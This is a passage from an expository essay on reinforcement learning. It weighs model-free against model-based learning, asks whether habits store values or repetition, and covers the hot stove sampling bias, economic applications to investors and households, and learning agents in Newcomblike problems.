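- B gains 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

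so the player should now lean towards B, the symbol she did not choose. A loss on blue has the opposite effect, since B becomes the symbol to avoid. Each method therefore has its own pattern of staying with the first symbol or switching:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | stay | stay |
| Common transition, no win | switch | switch |
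| Rare transition, win | stay | switch |
| Rare transition, no win | switch | stay |

Participants were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, as a model-free learner would be, but their choices also depended on the kind of transition, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. When the researchers fitted a mixture of model-free and model-based learning to each person's choices, the median weight on the model-free method was 61%, though the balance varied a lot from person to person.

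Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected model-based predictions as well as model-free ones, and more so in people whose choices were more model-based. In the theory of two separate systems, prediction errors in this region come from the model-free system alone. Daw and colleagues took their finding as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner.

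It is also unclear whether the model-free part of the mixture has much to do with habits. De Wit and colleagues describe three studies in which the same people did both a two-step task and a devaluation test. People who were more model-based in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation. Their adjustment was unrelated to how model-free they were, although a strong model-free influence should make someone slow to adjust.

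### Wrong models that look model-free

A person can plan with a model and still produce the model-free pattern if the model is wrong. Suppose a player expects each action to lead where it last led. She chooses A, lands on blue and wins, so she chooses A again to get back to blue. If she had lost, she would have avoided A to stay away from blue. Her choices match the model-free column in every row of the table, yet she is predicting the result of each action and valuing it.

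Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that confusion of this kind explains much of the evidence for model-free learning in the task. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had set out to study habits but found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story in which the transitions had physical causes. With the new instructions, people on average made almost purely model-based choices, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

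The two researchers also simulated players who planned with incorrect models. The usual analysis often classified these players as partly model-based and partly model-free, though none had a model-free component. When the researchers reanalysed data from earlier experiments, they found ample signs that real participants had also formed incorrect models.

The experiment with the new instructions doesn't rule out the original interpretation. A vivid story makes planning easier, so it may have changed how people chose instead of revealing how they had already been choosing. This objection doesn't apply to the simulations, which show that a fitted weight of 61% can come from people who aren't using a model-free system.

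Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, point out that devaluation tests can also misclassify learners, in either direction. To respond to devaluation, a planner has to notice that the goal has changed, search its model for a way to the new goal, and act on the result. A failure at any of these stages looks like a habit. Conversely, a model-free learner with a good memory for context can adapt quickly enough to look like a planner. Some people may use neither method. A player who remembers only the last trial, repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost, is hard to tell apart from a model-free learner.

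These objections are weaker against the rat experiments, because those experiments do not rest on one pattern of choices. Longer training and damage to different brain areas shift the rats' behaviour in the directions that the two-system theory predicts, and a misunderstanding of the task would be unlikely to produce the same shifts.

### What moves people towards planning

If the brain weighs the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, people should plan more when planning earns them more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When models matter* with 140 students and a simpler version of the two-step task. Each trial began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the reward on each planet drifted over time. A player who wins on the red planet with a ship from the first pair can use that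 information when the second pair appears, but only if she knows which ship in the second pair goes to red. A model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

In the first half of the experiment, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, so repeating whatever had just worked was good enough. The other group saw the pair change 80% of the time. Nobody told either group about this. In the second half, both groups had the same even mixture of repeats and changes. The group that had seen frequent changes had an average model-based weight of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the other group. It seems to have learned that planning was worth the effort and kept doing it.

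The effect was fairly small, and it depended on the fitted model. When Held and colleagues directly compared how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. They accept that people who seem model-free may be using a wrong model, but argue that their result would still be interesting because it would show that people learn when a crude model that requires little computation is good enough.

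Other experiments have found that mental load, stress and the size of the stakes can change how much people plan. Together with the work on time pressure, these results suggest that the courier is most likely to drive to the bridge out of habit when he is rushed and his mornings are all alike. If his depot kept changing, he would have more reason to keep a map of the river in mind.

### The coin at the end of the level

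Artificial agents can also keep doing what used to work after it stops serving its purpose. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent has to run and jump through a level to reach a coin. In experiments published in 2022, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still ran to the end of the level. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but does not pursue the goal its designers intended.

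Unlike the rat's pellets, the coin had kept its value, and only its position had changed. During training, running to the end and going for the coin had earned the same reward on every level, so more practice on those levels could not have favoured one over the other. To learn to go for the coin rather than run to the end, the agents needed some levels where the coin was somewhere else.

As in the two-step task, the agent's behavior is ambiguous. An agent may run to the end of the level because it simply tends to move right, without predicting where that leads. But an agent that planned its route with an accurate map of the level would run to the same place if it had learned to value the end wall instead of the coin. Moving the coin shows that the agent is not pursuing it, but does not show which explanation is correct.

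## Whether habits store values or only repetition

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may be relying on a value cached during training, or it may press only because it has pressed so often before. In the second case, its habit contains no estimate of reward.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The main biological evidence for cached values comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that these neurons behave much like the prediction error in a learning algorithm. In monkeys, these neurons fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light has reliably come before the juice, the burst follows the light instead, and the juice causes little change. If the juice then fails to arrive, the neurons fire less than usual when it was due.

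A dopamine prediction error signal could update a cached value, as *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains. The signal also seems to reflect what a reward is worth to the animal. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) describes two gambles with equal chances of a small or a large drink. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres and the other 0.1 or 1.2. Both averaged 0.65, but the animals' choices implied that they valued the second more. A value-learning algorithm given the recorded dopamine responses also learned a higher value for the second gamble.

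These results are good evidence that animals learn values, but they don't show that habits store those values. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in rats learning to predict neutral cues, dopamine release tracked errors in those predictions as well as errors in predicting reward. An animal could use errors in predicting neutral cues to build a world model, so a dopamine prediction error is not in itself a sign of a cached value.

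### Strengthening by repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, proposed that a habit grows stronger whenever an agent repeats an action, whatever the outcome. The idea revives Thorndike's law of exercise. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, sets out their update rule, which looks like this beside the delta rule:

- cached value: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)
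- habit strength: H ← H + α(a − H)

The agent updates the habit strength of every action, and a is 1 for the action it just took and 0 for the others. The bracket in the second rule is an action prediction error, the difference between what the agent did and how strongly its habits predicted it. Reward does not appear in the rule.

The courier's first three bridge trips (on time, on time and late) left him with a cached value of 0.171. His habit strength, also starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1, would reach 0.271 after the same trips, because the late trip strengthens the habit as much as an on-time trip would.

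On its own, the second rule doesn't help the courier find the better route. If he used his habit strengths directly as probabilities, he would be following the Cross rule with a reward of 1 every morning, even when he was late. His choice of route would then drift like the tap on the dashboard, and he might well end up always taking the tunnel.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig therefore combined the habit process with a goal-directed one that learns from reward. A third component weights the two processes. It gives more weight to the goal-directed process when the available actions differ a lot in value, and more to the habit process when one action has become much more habitual than the others.

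Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, simulated an agent of this kind. For 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and then the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed process soon learned that B was now better. The habit process kept favouring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for a long time. Because the habit process counts every action, including those the goal-directed process chose, it gradually comes to favour whatever the agent usually does.

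One argument for this account comes from experiments that change the rules so that pressing a lever no longer helps. Overtrained animals are slow to stop pressing. Collingwood restates an argument by Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine that a model-free learner ought to stop, because it can learn from experience that doing nothing now works better. This doesn't settle the matter, since a cached value updated with a small step size would also change slowly.

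Miller and colleagues also note that brain lesions separate habits from goal-directed behaviour, while model-free and model-based signals appear in largely the same brain areas. They suggest that both kinds of reinforcement learning belong to the goal-directed system and that habits are something else. But overlapping signals can't establish what a habit stores. A better test would use cases where learning from value and learning from repetition push behaviour in opposite directions, as they do after a mistake.

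### Learning from mistakes under load

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) applied this test to seven datasets covering 594 people, including students, children as young as eight, and patients with schizophrenia. Participants saw one picture at a time, such as a cow or an elephant, and had to learn which of three keys went with each. In six of the datasets, the feedback was always truthful. Each block used a new set of two to six pictures, and each picture usually came up 10 to 15 times.

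The number of pictures matters because people can hold only a few things in working memory, the short-term store that keeps information ready for use. With two or three pictures, participants could remember what had worked and were soon close to perfect. With six, they improved gradually, which suggests that they relied more on a slower process. Researchers had usually assumed this process was the delta rule.

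Suppose the left key is correct for the cow, and a participant has already pressed the middle key twice and the right key once. If the stored numbers all start at 0.33 and the step size is 0.1, the two rules give

- cached value: 0.27 for the middle key and 0.30 for the right key
- strength from repetition: 0.46 for the middle key and 0.40 for the right key

So if the participant makes another mistake, a learner of values should be more likely to press the right key, while a learner of repetition should be more likely to press the middle key.

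When blocks had few pictures, people avoided repeating their mistakes. This avoidance disappeared in six-picture blocks in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in large blocks tended to be the ones they had already made most often. General carelessness can't explain why the avoidance disappeared, because people careless enough to hide it would have been much less accurate than these people were.

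Collins then fitted models that combined two processes. In all of them, working memory stores a correct answer perfectly after one trial but soon starts to lose it. Its influence also shrinks when there are more pictures than it can hold. For someone with a capacity of three, it has half as much influence over choices with six pictures as with three.

When the slow process was the delta rule, the models predicted that people would still clearly avoid past mistakes with six pictures, even if the delta rule learned nothing from mistakes, because working memory still had some influence. To cancel that influence, the slow process had to favour repeating mistakes. In all six datasets, the best model did this by scoring a wrong answer as 1, the same as a right one. Collins also tried several other changes, including forgetting in the delta rule and a preference for particular keys, but none reproduced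 the pattern.

The slow process in the winning model can learn a little from reward on its own. A wrong answer changes the strength in the same direction as a right one, but the model allows the change to be smaller, so right answers can gain strength faster. Collins also fitted a version with equal step sizes, in which the value given to a wrong answer could be anything from 0 to 1. The best-fitting value was high for most people, so the similar treatment of right and wrong answers does not depend on allowing different step sizes.

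The seventh dataset tested whether the result would hold when feedback was unreliable, which gave people more reason to average it over trials. The correct key earned positive feedback 92% of the time in some blocks and 77% in others, and the 34 participants knew that the feedback was unreliable. A model combining working memory with a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their outcome again fitted best.

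### How memory and repetition learn together

Collins argues that neither process could learn the task properly alone. Working memory forgets and can handle only a few pictures, while repetition doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Together they can learn a good policy, as in the example of the courier choosing a route.

Suppose he remembers only how his latest trip on each route went, and choosing from this memory leads him to the bridge 70% of the time. That rate never improves, because he forgets all earlier trips. Suppose also that he chooses from memory on half the mornings and from habit on the other half. His habitual choices follow the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.25, and each route starts with a habit strength of 0.5.

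1. At first, habit has no preference, so he takes the bridge on 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% of mornings.
2. Habit strength follows how often he takes each route, so it moves towards 0.6 for the bridge and 0.4 for the tunnel.
3. With those strengths, the softmax rule chooses the bridge 69% of the time, which raises the overall share to about 70%.
4. The larger share strengthens the habit again. The process levels off when he takes the bridge on about 81% of all mornings, and on about 92% of the mornings that habit controls.

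He ends up taking the bridge more reliably by habit than by the memory that trained the habit. Reward affects memory, memory affects which route he takes, and the route he takes affects habit, but no part of him stores the average reward of either route. The bridge's habit strength of 0.81 measures only how often he goes that way. It is close to the bridge's 80% punctuality but is not an estimate of it.

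Without memory, the same habit process would amplify any early chance preference, so it would be as likely to settle on the tunnel as on the bridge. With memory, even a courier who began with a strong tunnel habit would gradually switch to the bridge. Memory would guide his choice on half the mornings, when he would usually take the bridge, and those trips would strengthen the bridge habit.

Collins found much the same in simulations with two options and 50 trials, where the memory process held only the last result for each option. Repetition alone performed at chance however good the better option was, but when memory guided half the choices, the repetition process learned a policy that resembled the delta rule's. This may be why psychologists often find evidence of cached values. In a task with two options, avoiding the wrong one is the same as repeating the right one, so it is hard to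 tell whether a habit stores values or only repetition.

### Action prediction errors in mice

Mice provide more direct evidence that brains can learn by repetition. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to go to a port on one side after mostly low tones and on the other side after mostly high ones. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, where it behaved like a reward prediction error, and in the tail of the striatum, further back in the brain.

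In the tail, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to rewards, even when they were larger or smaller than usual. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed or turning angle did not account for this. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same movement grew again. An action prediction error should change in this way, because a movement becomes less surprising with practice and more surprising after an unfamiliar sound.

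The researchers then interfered with the system to find out what it does:

- They destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 others and never became as good. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply the tail had a similar effect.
- They temporarily silenced the tail in expert mice, whose performance suffered. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, an area linked to goal-directed behaviour, did not have this effect.
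- They used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice. Over the session, the mice increasingly favoured that choice, though the light did not alter the choice they were making at the time. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no effect.

The light did not seem to act as a reward. Mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it, and it did not make them prefer one port in a separate free-choice test. The dopamine therefore seems to have strengthened the link between a sound and a movement without making the movement more attractive. This is the best evidence so far that a brain has a teaching signal for repetition.

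It is weaker evidence that ordinary habits depend on this signal. The same region also responds to threats such as loud sounds, possibly through a different group of dopamine neurons. When the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025) announced the results, the team was still testing whether habits need action prediction errors.

The mouse results support adding repetition to value learning, whereas Collins found no need for cached values. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, an actor-critic driven by reward prediction errors learns the task first. The repetition process can't learn the task alone, but it speeds up learning once the mouse has begun to favour the right answers, and it gradually takes over. In line with this, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training and began to matter consistently once mice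 were right more than 65% of the time.

For a brain that has already learned which actions bring reward, one possible benefit of also keeping a record of its own repetitions is simplicity. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial agent with two neural networks. The first learned to reach whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the second learned a simplified version of the first one's behaviour. Since one goal came up more often, the second network learned to ignore the cue. With the first network removed, the agent always went to the more common goal, much as people with prefrontal damage drift towards familiar destinations. But agents with this design learned new tasks of the same kind faster, because they could start from what had usually worked.

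### Memory beyond a running average

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, criticised the usual account on different grounds. They asked 862 people to choose repeatedly among four options, each paying between 1 and 100 points. The payoffs drifted over 150 trials, so people had to keep learning. The researchers then tested how well different models predicted the choices of people whose data they had not used to build the models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

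The best conventional model used the delta rule, some forgetting and a tendency to repeat or switch away from the last action. It predicted 60.6% of choices. Eckstein and colleagues then replaced its equations with neural networks that could learn any update rule but still stored only one value per action. This version predicted 60.8%, and the rule it learned was close to the delta rule. So among models that store only one value per action, the delta rule describes people's choices about as well as any.

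Letting the value of one action depend on the values of the others raised the figure to 65.4%. Adding separate memories of past rewards and past actions raised it to 68.3%, as high as a neural network with no such structure. This last model computed values directly from the latest reward instead of keeping running averages, but its memory of earlier rewards determined how much a given number of points was worth.

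People were more likely to stay with an option whose payoff had just risen, as if they expected it to go on rising. A running average doesn't capture this trend. Suppose one option pays 50 points and then 70, while another pays 90 and then 70. With a starting value of 50 and a step size of 0.5, the delta rule values the first at 60 and the second at 70, even though the first rose and the second fell. People also tended to stick with one option for a long stretch and then try all four in turn, which the simpler models did much less often.

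These results fit only part of the repetition account. Eckstein and colleagues found that keeping the memory of actions separate from the memory of rewards did not make the predictions worse, so past actions seem to influence choice independently of reward. But some parts of the reward memory reflected the whole history of a block, which a process that only counts actions could not do. A model with a rich memory may predict well partly because its memory captures what kind of person is choosing. The researchers' checks suggest that this can't explain the main results on its own, though it may contribute to them.

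### How far the results reach

Collins's task might be a special case. When feedback is always truthful, one success identifies the right key, so people have little reason to learn an average. Collins doubts that they switch off value learning for this reason, because researchers usually regard it as automatic and the result was the same with unreliable feedback. But the version with unreliable feedback had only 34 participants, and nobody has yet separated the two processes as carefully in most other learning tasks.

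Two other analyses favour repetition. Collingwood reanalysed the experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues made people respond very quickly, and found that a model in which habits form from action prediction errors best described most participants' behaviour. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) found that habits in its task grew with the number of repetitions alone. These conclusions depend on which models the researchers compared, and a different version of value learning might do better.

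Some evidence does suggest that people learn cached values. Collins notes that when people make choices some time after learning, with no feedback and no help from working memory, the results agree with standard accounts of value learning. A model that combined working memory, cached values and repetition also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, although it fit no better than the model without cached values. So people may well learn cached values that had little influence in this task.

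Even if habits store only repetition, working memory and repetition together may still count as model-free reinforcement learning when judged by behaviour alone. Reward changes what the person does, and the policy improves without predicting what an action will lead to. The working memory in the model is a table of cached values with a very large step size and rapid forgetting. Collins resists the model-free label because psychologists normally use it for a slow process without working memory's capacity limits, and the slow process in this model, repetition, does not learn from reward prediction errors.

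What the person knows may also differ. Someone who remembers that the left key was correct for the cow can probably say so, and can use that fact to predict the result of pressing it again. They would then have a small world model, and a belief about what works, at the very start of learning. This is a guess, because Collins did not ask participants what they knew. If it is right, a courier who learned this way would at first remember that the bridge had got him there on time. He would take the bridge without any such belief only later, once the habit was strong and he had forgotten the trips that started it.

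## How learning only from one's own choices biases behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error sees only the results of the options it tries, whether it stores those results as values, memories or habits. If the courier is late on his first few bridge mornings and switches to the tunnel, he misses the punctual mornings that would have changed his mind about the bridge. If he instead has a lucky run in the tunnel, he keeps taking it and eventually learns how unreliable it is. The agent therefore corrects its overestimates more readily than its underestimates.

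### One loss and no second try

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that always pays 0 or a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. The risky option is better, since it pays 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The agent keeps a cached value for it by the delta rule, with a step size of 0.5 and a starting value of 0. It takes the risky option unless that value is below 0, and it never explores. The effect of its first loss depends on when the loss comes:

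- on the first try: 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5
- after one win: 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.25
- after two wins: 0.75 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.75) = −0.125

Wins never raise the risky option's value to 1, so a single loss always takes that value below 0. The agent then switches to the safe option, which gives a reward of 0 every time, and never updates its value for the risky one again. After five tries, it still chooses the risky option only if it won all five. The probability of that is 0.6⁵, so only 7.8% of such learners still choose the risky option, even though it is the better one.

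None of the learners ends up with the right value for the risky option, and most undervalue it. The 92.2% who have stopped choosing it value it below 0, and the rest value it at 0.97. The average over all of them is −0.21. If they had been forced to take the risky option five times, the average would have been 0.19, close to the true 0.2. So the bias arises because the agent's estimate determines whether it collects more evidence, not because the delta rule itself produces low estimates.

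A step size of 0.5 is large, and more careful averaging reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. An agent that values the risky option at the plain average of its results stops choosing it as soon as losses outnumber wins. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that this eventually happens is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. They explored whether learning from experience could by itself explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which is usually attributed to cautious characters or cultures.

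The difference matters to anyone who tries to read preferences off behaviour. Suppose an economist meets the learners above after their five tries and assumes that they know the odds. More than nine in ten turn down a gamble that is worth 0.2 on average. To explain this, the economist gives winning 1 a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0, and then solves for the utility of losing 1:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) < 0, so u(−1) < −1.5

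These people learned by a rule that treats a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 as equal and opposite. The economist is therefore wrong to conclude that a loss hurts them at least one and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases them. The economist's curve shows a risk aversion that the learners don't have, though some utility function might still describe what they do.

More sophisticated learners have the same problem. Jerker Denrell showed in 2007 that a risk-neutral decision maker can learn to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff and a symmetric distribution, even when following an optimal learning policy. After a long enough bad run, it makes sense to stop gambling, because the likely loss from another try exceeds the value of the information. But a learner who has settled on the sure thing gets no new information about the gamble and so never switches back, while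 those still gambling can have a bad run and quit at any time.

The bias can instead favour a gamble when it usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot. If it pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 9 otherwise, it averages 0, yet 59% of people who try it five times will see only wins. Deck B in the Iowa gambling task, with its one large penalty on the ninth card, attracts players in much the same way.

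### Sampling less instead of stopping

In many situations, people still occasionally encounter options they dislike. A firm that prefers graduates of one university will hire a few from another when it can't fill its positions. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists in such cases.

His example is a learner who samples payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average of all the samples is −0.141 in expectation, and it is below 0 for 58.7% of learners. Good and bad first impressions are equally common, but the extra samples dilute the good ones more. A first impression of 1 has a weight of 2/12 in the final average, so it shrinks to about 0.17, while a first impression of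 −1 has a weight of 2/3 and shrinks only to −0.67.

The result holds for any payoff distribution as long as a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. It also holds for a learner who gives more weight to recent results, as the delta rule does. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so it should matter most where people make up their minds on little evidence.

Denrell found that using Bayes' rule and allowing for sample size only partly avoids the problem. Averaged over all learners who do this, the final belief equals the starting expectation, so there is no bias in that sense. But when the payoffs and the starting expectations follow normal distributions, most of the learners end up below the average. Unlucky learners get too little new evidence to raise their estimates, while lucky ones get plenty, and it lowers the estimates of some of them. The minority who remain above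 the average are far enough above it to balance the rest.

Researchers have used this mechanism to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People learn whether a stranger deserves trust by trusting them, so those who don't may never find out. Online reviews have a similar flaw, because poor early reviews deter buyers who might have left better ones.

### What weakens the effect

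Exploration helps less than one might expect. In the example with a step size of 0.5, the value of the risky option is above 0 if the agent's latest result from it was a win, and below 0 if it was a loss. Suppose the agent tries the risky option on one round in ten even when it looks bad. After a loss, its next try comes ten rounds later on average, and 40% of those tries lose. In the long run, the agent takes the risky option, which is the better one, on only about 22% of rounds.

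If the agent instead sees the risky option's payoff on every round, even when it chooses the other option, the figure rises to 60%. Seeing these forgone payoffs breaks the loop because the agent's choice no longer determines what it learns. A smaller step size would raise both figures because one bad result would count for less.

People's choices show signs of the effect, but it is hard to isolate. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), 42 students in Kyoto chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three games, seeing only the payoff from the button they pressed. In the first game, one button always paid 3 points and the other paid 4 points with probability 0.8, an average of 3.2. The students chose the better, riskier button 48% of the time. Greg Barron and Ido Erev found 63% in an earlier experiment with the same game.

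People also often rely on a handful of results, which favours the risky button in this game. It usually pays 4, so it looks better in most small samples. Fujikawa concluded that the hot stove effect was strong enough to cancel this tendency, and stronger than the earlier work had suggested. In another game, the risky button paid 32 points with probability 0.1, also an average of 3.2. Small samples and the hot stove effect both favour the safe button there, and the students chose the risky one only 22% of the time.

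A difference between two groups is modest evidence, and the individual results are more informative. In the first game, three students pressed the risky button exactly once in 400 tries, as someone who got nothing on the first press might do. But two others never pressed it, so their caution can't have come from a bad result with that button. According to Fujikawa, researchers have found the clearest signs that people neglect rare outcomes in experiments that control the hot stove effect, for instance by showing people what the option they didn't choose would have paid.

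### Investors who learn from their own returns

An investor with no shares can easily look up what shares would have earned each day, but model-free learning doesn't use this information. Barberis and Jin (2026), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, simulated investors whose learning is partly model-free. Each year, an investor puts between 0% and 100% of her wealth into shares, in steps of 10%. Her model-free system is a Q-learner that treats each of these eleven allocations as an action and the return on her whole portfolio as the reward. Her model-based system learns how often each market return occurs and uses this to estimate the value of every allocation. She chooses an allocation based on a weighted average of the two systems' values.

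Suppose she starts with 20% in shares, and the market rises by 30%. Her portfolio grows by 6%, a logarithmic return of 0.058. With a step size of 0.5, the value of a 20% allocation rises from 0 to 0.029, while the other ten stay at 0. Under one of the softmax settings Barberis and Jin used, the probability that her model-free system picks 20% again rises from 9% to 19%. Her model-based system draws the opposite lesson, that she should have held more shares. (In most of the simulations, some of the credit also spreads to neighbouring allocations, such as 10% and 30%.)

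Purely model-free investors kept the same allocation from one year to the next about 40% of the time, compared with just over 10% for purely model-based ones. The model-free investors also ended up with very different allocations from one another, although they all had the same goal and no beliefs about the market. Economists usually attribute such differences to beliefs or attitudes to risk, but these arose because the investors happened to try different allocations early on and were rewarded for them.

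Barberis and Jin also use the model to explain why investors' allocations are only loosely related to their stated expectations. In surveys, investors' forecasts depend mostly on the last year or two of returns, but their allocations also depend on returns from long ago. Only the model-based system makes predictions, so an investor has to use it when she is asked for a forecast. Her model-free values change more slowly because each year mainly updates the value of the allocation she chose, and the values of the others still reflect older returns. In all 480 versions of the simulation that gave the model-free system any weight, allocations depended more on the distant past than beliefs did.

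Allocations also respond weakly to beliefs. In a survey of clients of the fund company Vanguard, investors who expected a return one percentage point higher held only about one percentage point more in shares, much less than a standard model of portfolio choice predicts. An equal mixture of the two systems came close to that figure. When Barberis and Jin fitted the model to several such facts at once, they obtained a weight of 0.38 for the model-based system and 0.62 for the model-free system.

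This fit is suggestive at best, because a simulation may reproduce known facts for the wrong reason. Investors who pay attention only occasionally would also leave their allocations alone and respond weakly to their own forecasts. Barberis and Jin found that models of such inattention do worse at explaining why people give more weight to returns they have lived through as investors than to those from just before they started. A more direct test would check whether investors go back to the allocations that have paid off for them personally. That would require records of many individuals' holdings and returns over many years.

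### Households after unemployment

*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) applies a similar idea to household spending, where two findings are hard to reconcile. People with more past unemployment spend less than others with the same income and wealth. Yet when unemployed Americans received extra benefits in 2020, those who had previously had low savings spent 53 cents of each extra dollar within about a month, compared with 29 cents for those who had had high savings. The benefits were large enough that neither group was short of cash.

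The simulated households know their budgets but not how likely they are to lose their jobs. They use a neural network to estimate the value of carrying a given amount of savings into the next quarter. They start with accurate estimates and update them from prediction errors. When a household loses its income, its savings turn out to be worth less than expected, so the update lowers the network's estimates, most near the household's current savings and less for larger amounts. Having more savings then looks better by comparison, so the household spends less. But the benefit of each extra dollar saved also shrinks faster as savings grow, so the household spends more of a large windfall.

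In the simulation, households that started with low savings spent 50 cents of each extra dollar and those that started with high savings spent 34 cents, which is close to the real figures. A household that was only pessimistic would behave differently. When Kaplowitz gave a household inflated beliefs about the risk of unemployment and let it plan perfectly, it spent less in general and also spent less of a windfall. An observer who attributed the learning household's thrift to pessimism would therefore mispredict its response to a windfall.

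The model does less well elsewhere. Past unemployment lowered spending in the model with a coefficient of −0.038, compared with −0.280 in the data, although the two figures refer to periods of different lengths. The gap between low and high savers also depended on when Kaplowitz sorted the households by their savings. Sorting them after 5 or 10 quarters instead of at the start made the gap larger, but sorting them after 15 or more made it small and not statistically significant. The mechanism only partly resembles the hot stove effect. A household can lose its income whatever it chooses, but it updates its estimates mainly around the savings it has, and never tries a different amount just to learn more.

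### When the world responds to the policy

So far, the payoffs have not depended on how the agent tends to choose. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where they do. Suppose a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The car learns that careful driving is better, because it avoids accidents and takes only a little longer. But it learns this while other drivers don't expect it to be careful. Once it always drives carefully and they know this, they cut in front of it.

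The name of these environments comes from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. If p is the probability that the agent takes only the closed box, the average rewards are

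- closed box only: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Taking both boxes gives a reward 5 higher than taking only the closed box, whatever the agent's policy. An agent that stores a value for each action therefore learns to take both, and its average reward falls towards 5 as it learns. If it always took only the closed box, it would get 10. The guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy doesn't apply here, because it requires results to depend only on the situation and the action.

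Bell and colleagues proved that if an agent of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. The argument assumes that the agent's values become accurate if its policy settles, and that it increasingly picks the action with the highest value. If the agent kept taking an inferior action, its values would eventually reflect this, and it would switch to a better one. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

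That result requires the agent to keep exploring. Without exploration, an agent that starts by taking only the closed box could keep doing so forever, collecting 10 each time, because it never discovers that taking both boxes would yield more. The same loop that keeps the learner in the first example away from a good gamble would keep this agent on the best policy.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, goes wherever the man is more likely to be. In Bell and colleagues' version, the man gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and Death picks each city with the same probability as the man does. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But an agent that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one can't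 follow an even mixture. It favours Damascus until that goes badly, then does the same with Aleppo, and keeps alternating.

A softmax agent can choose evenly, and in simulations of a similar problem it usually settled on the right mixture if its temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and an agent close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They proved that such an agent almost surely never settles.

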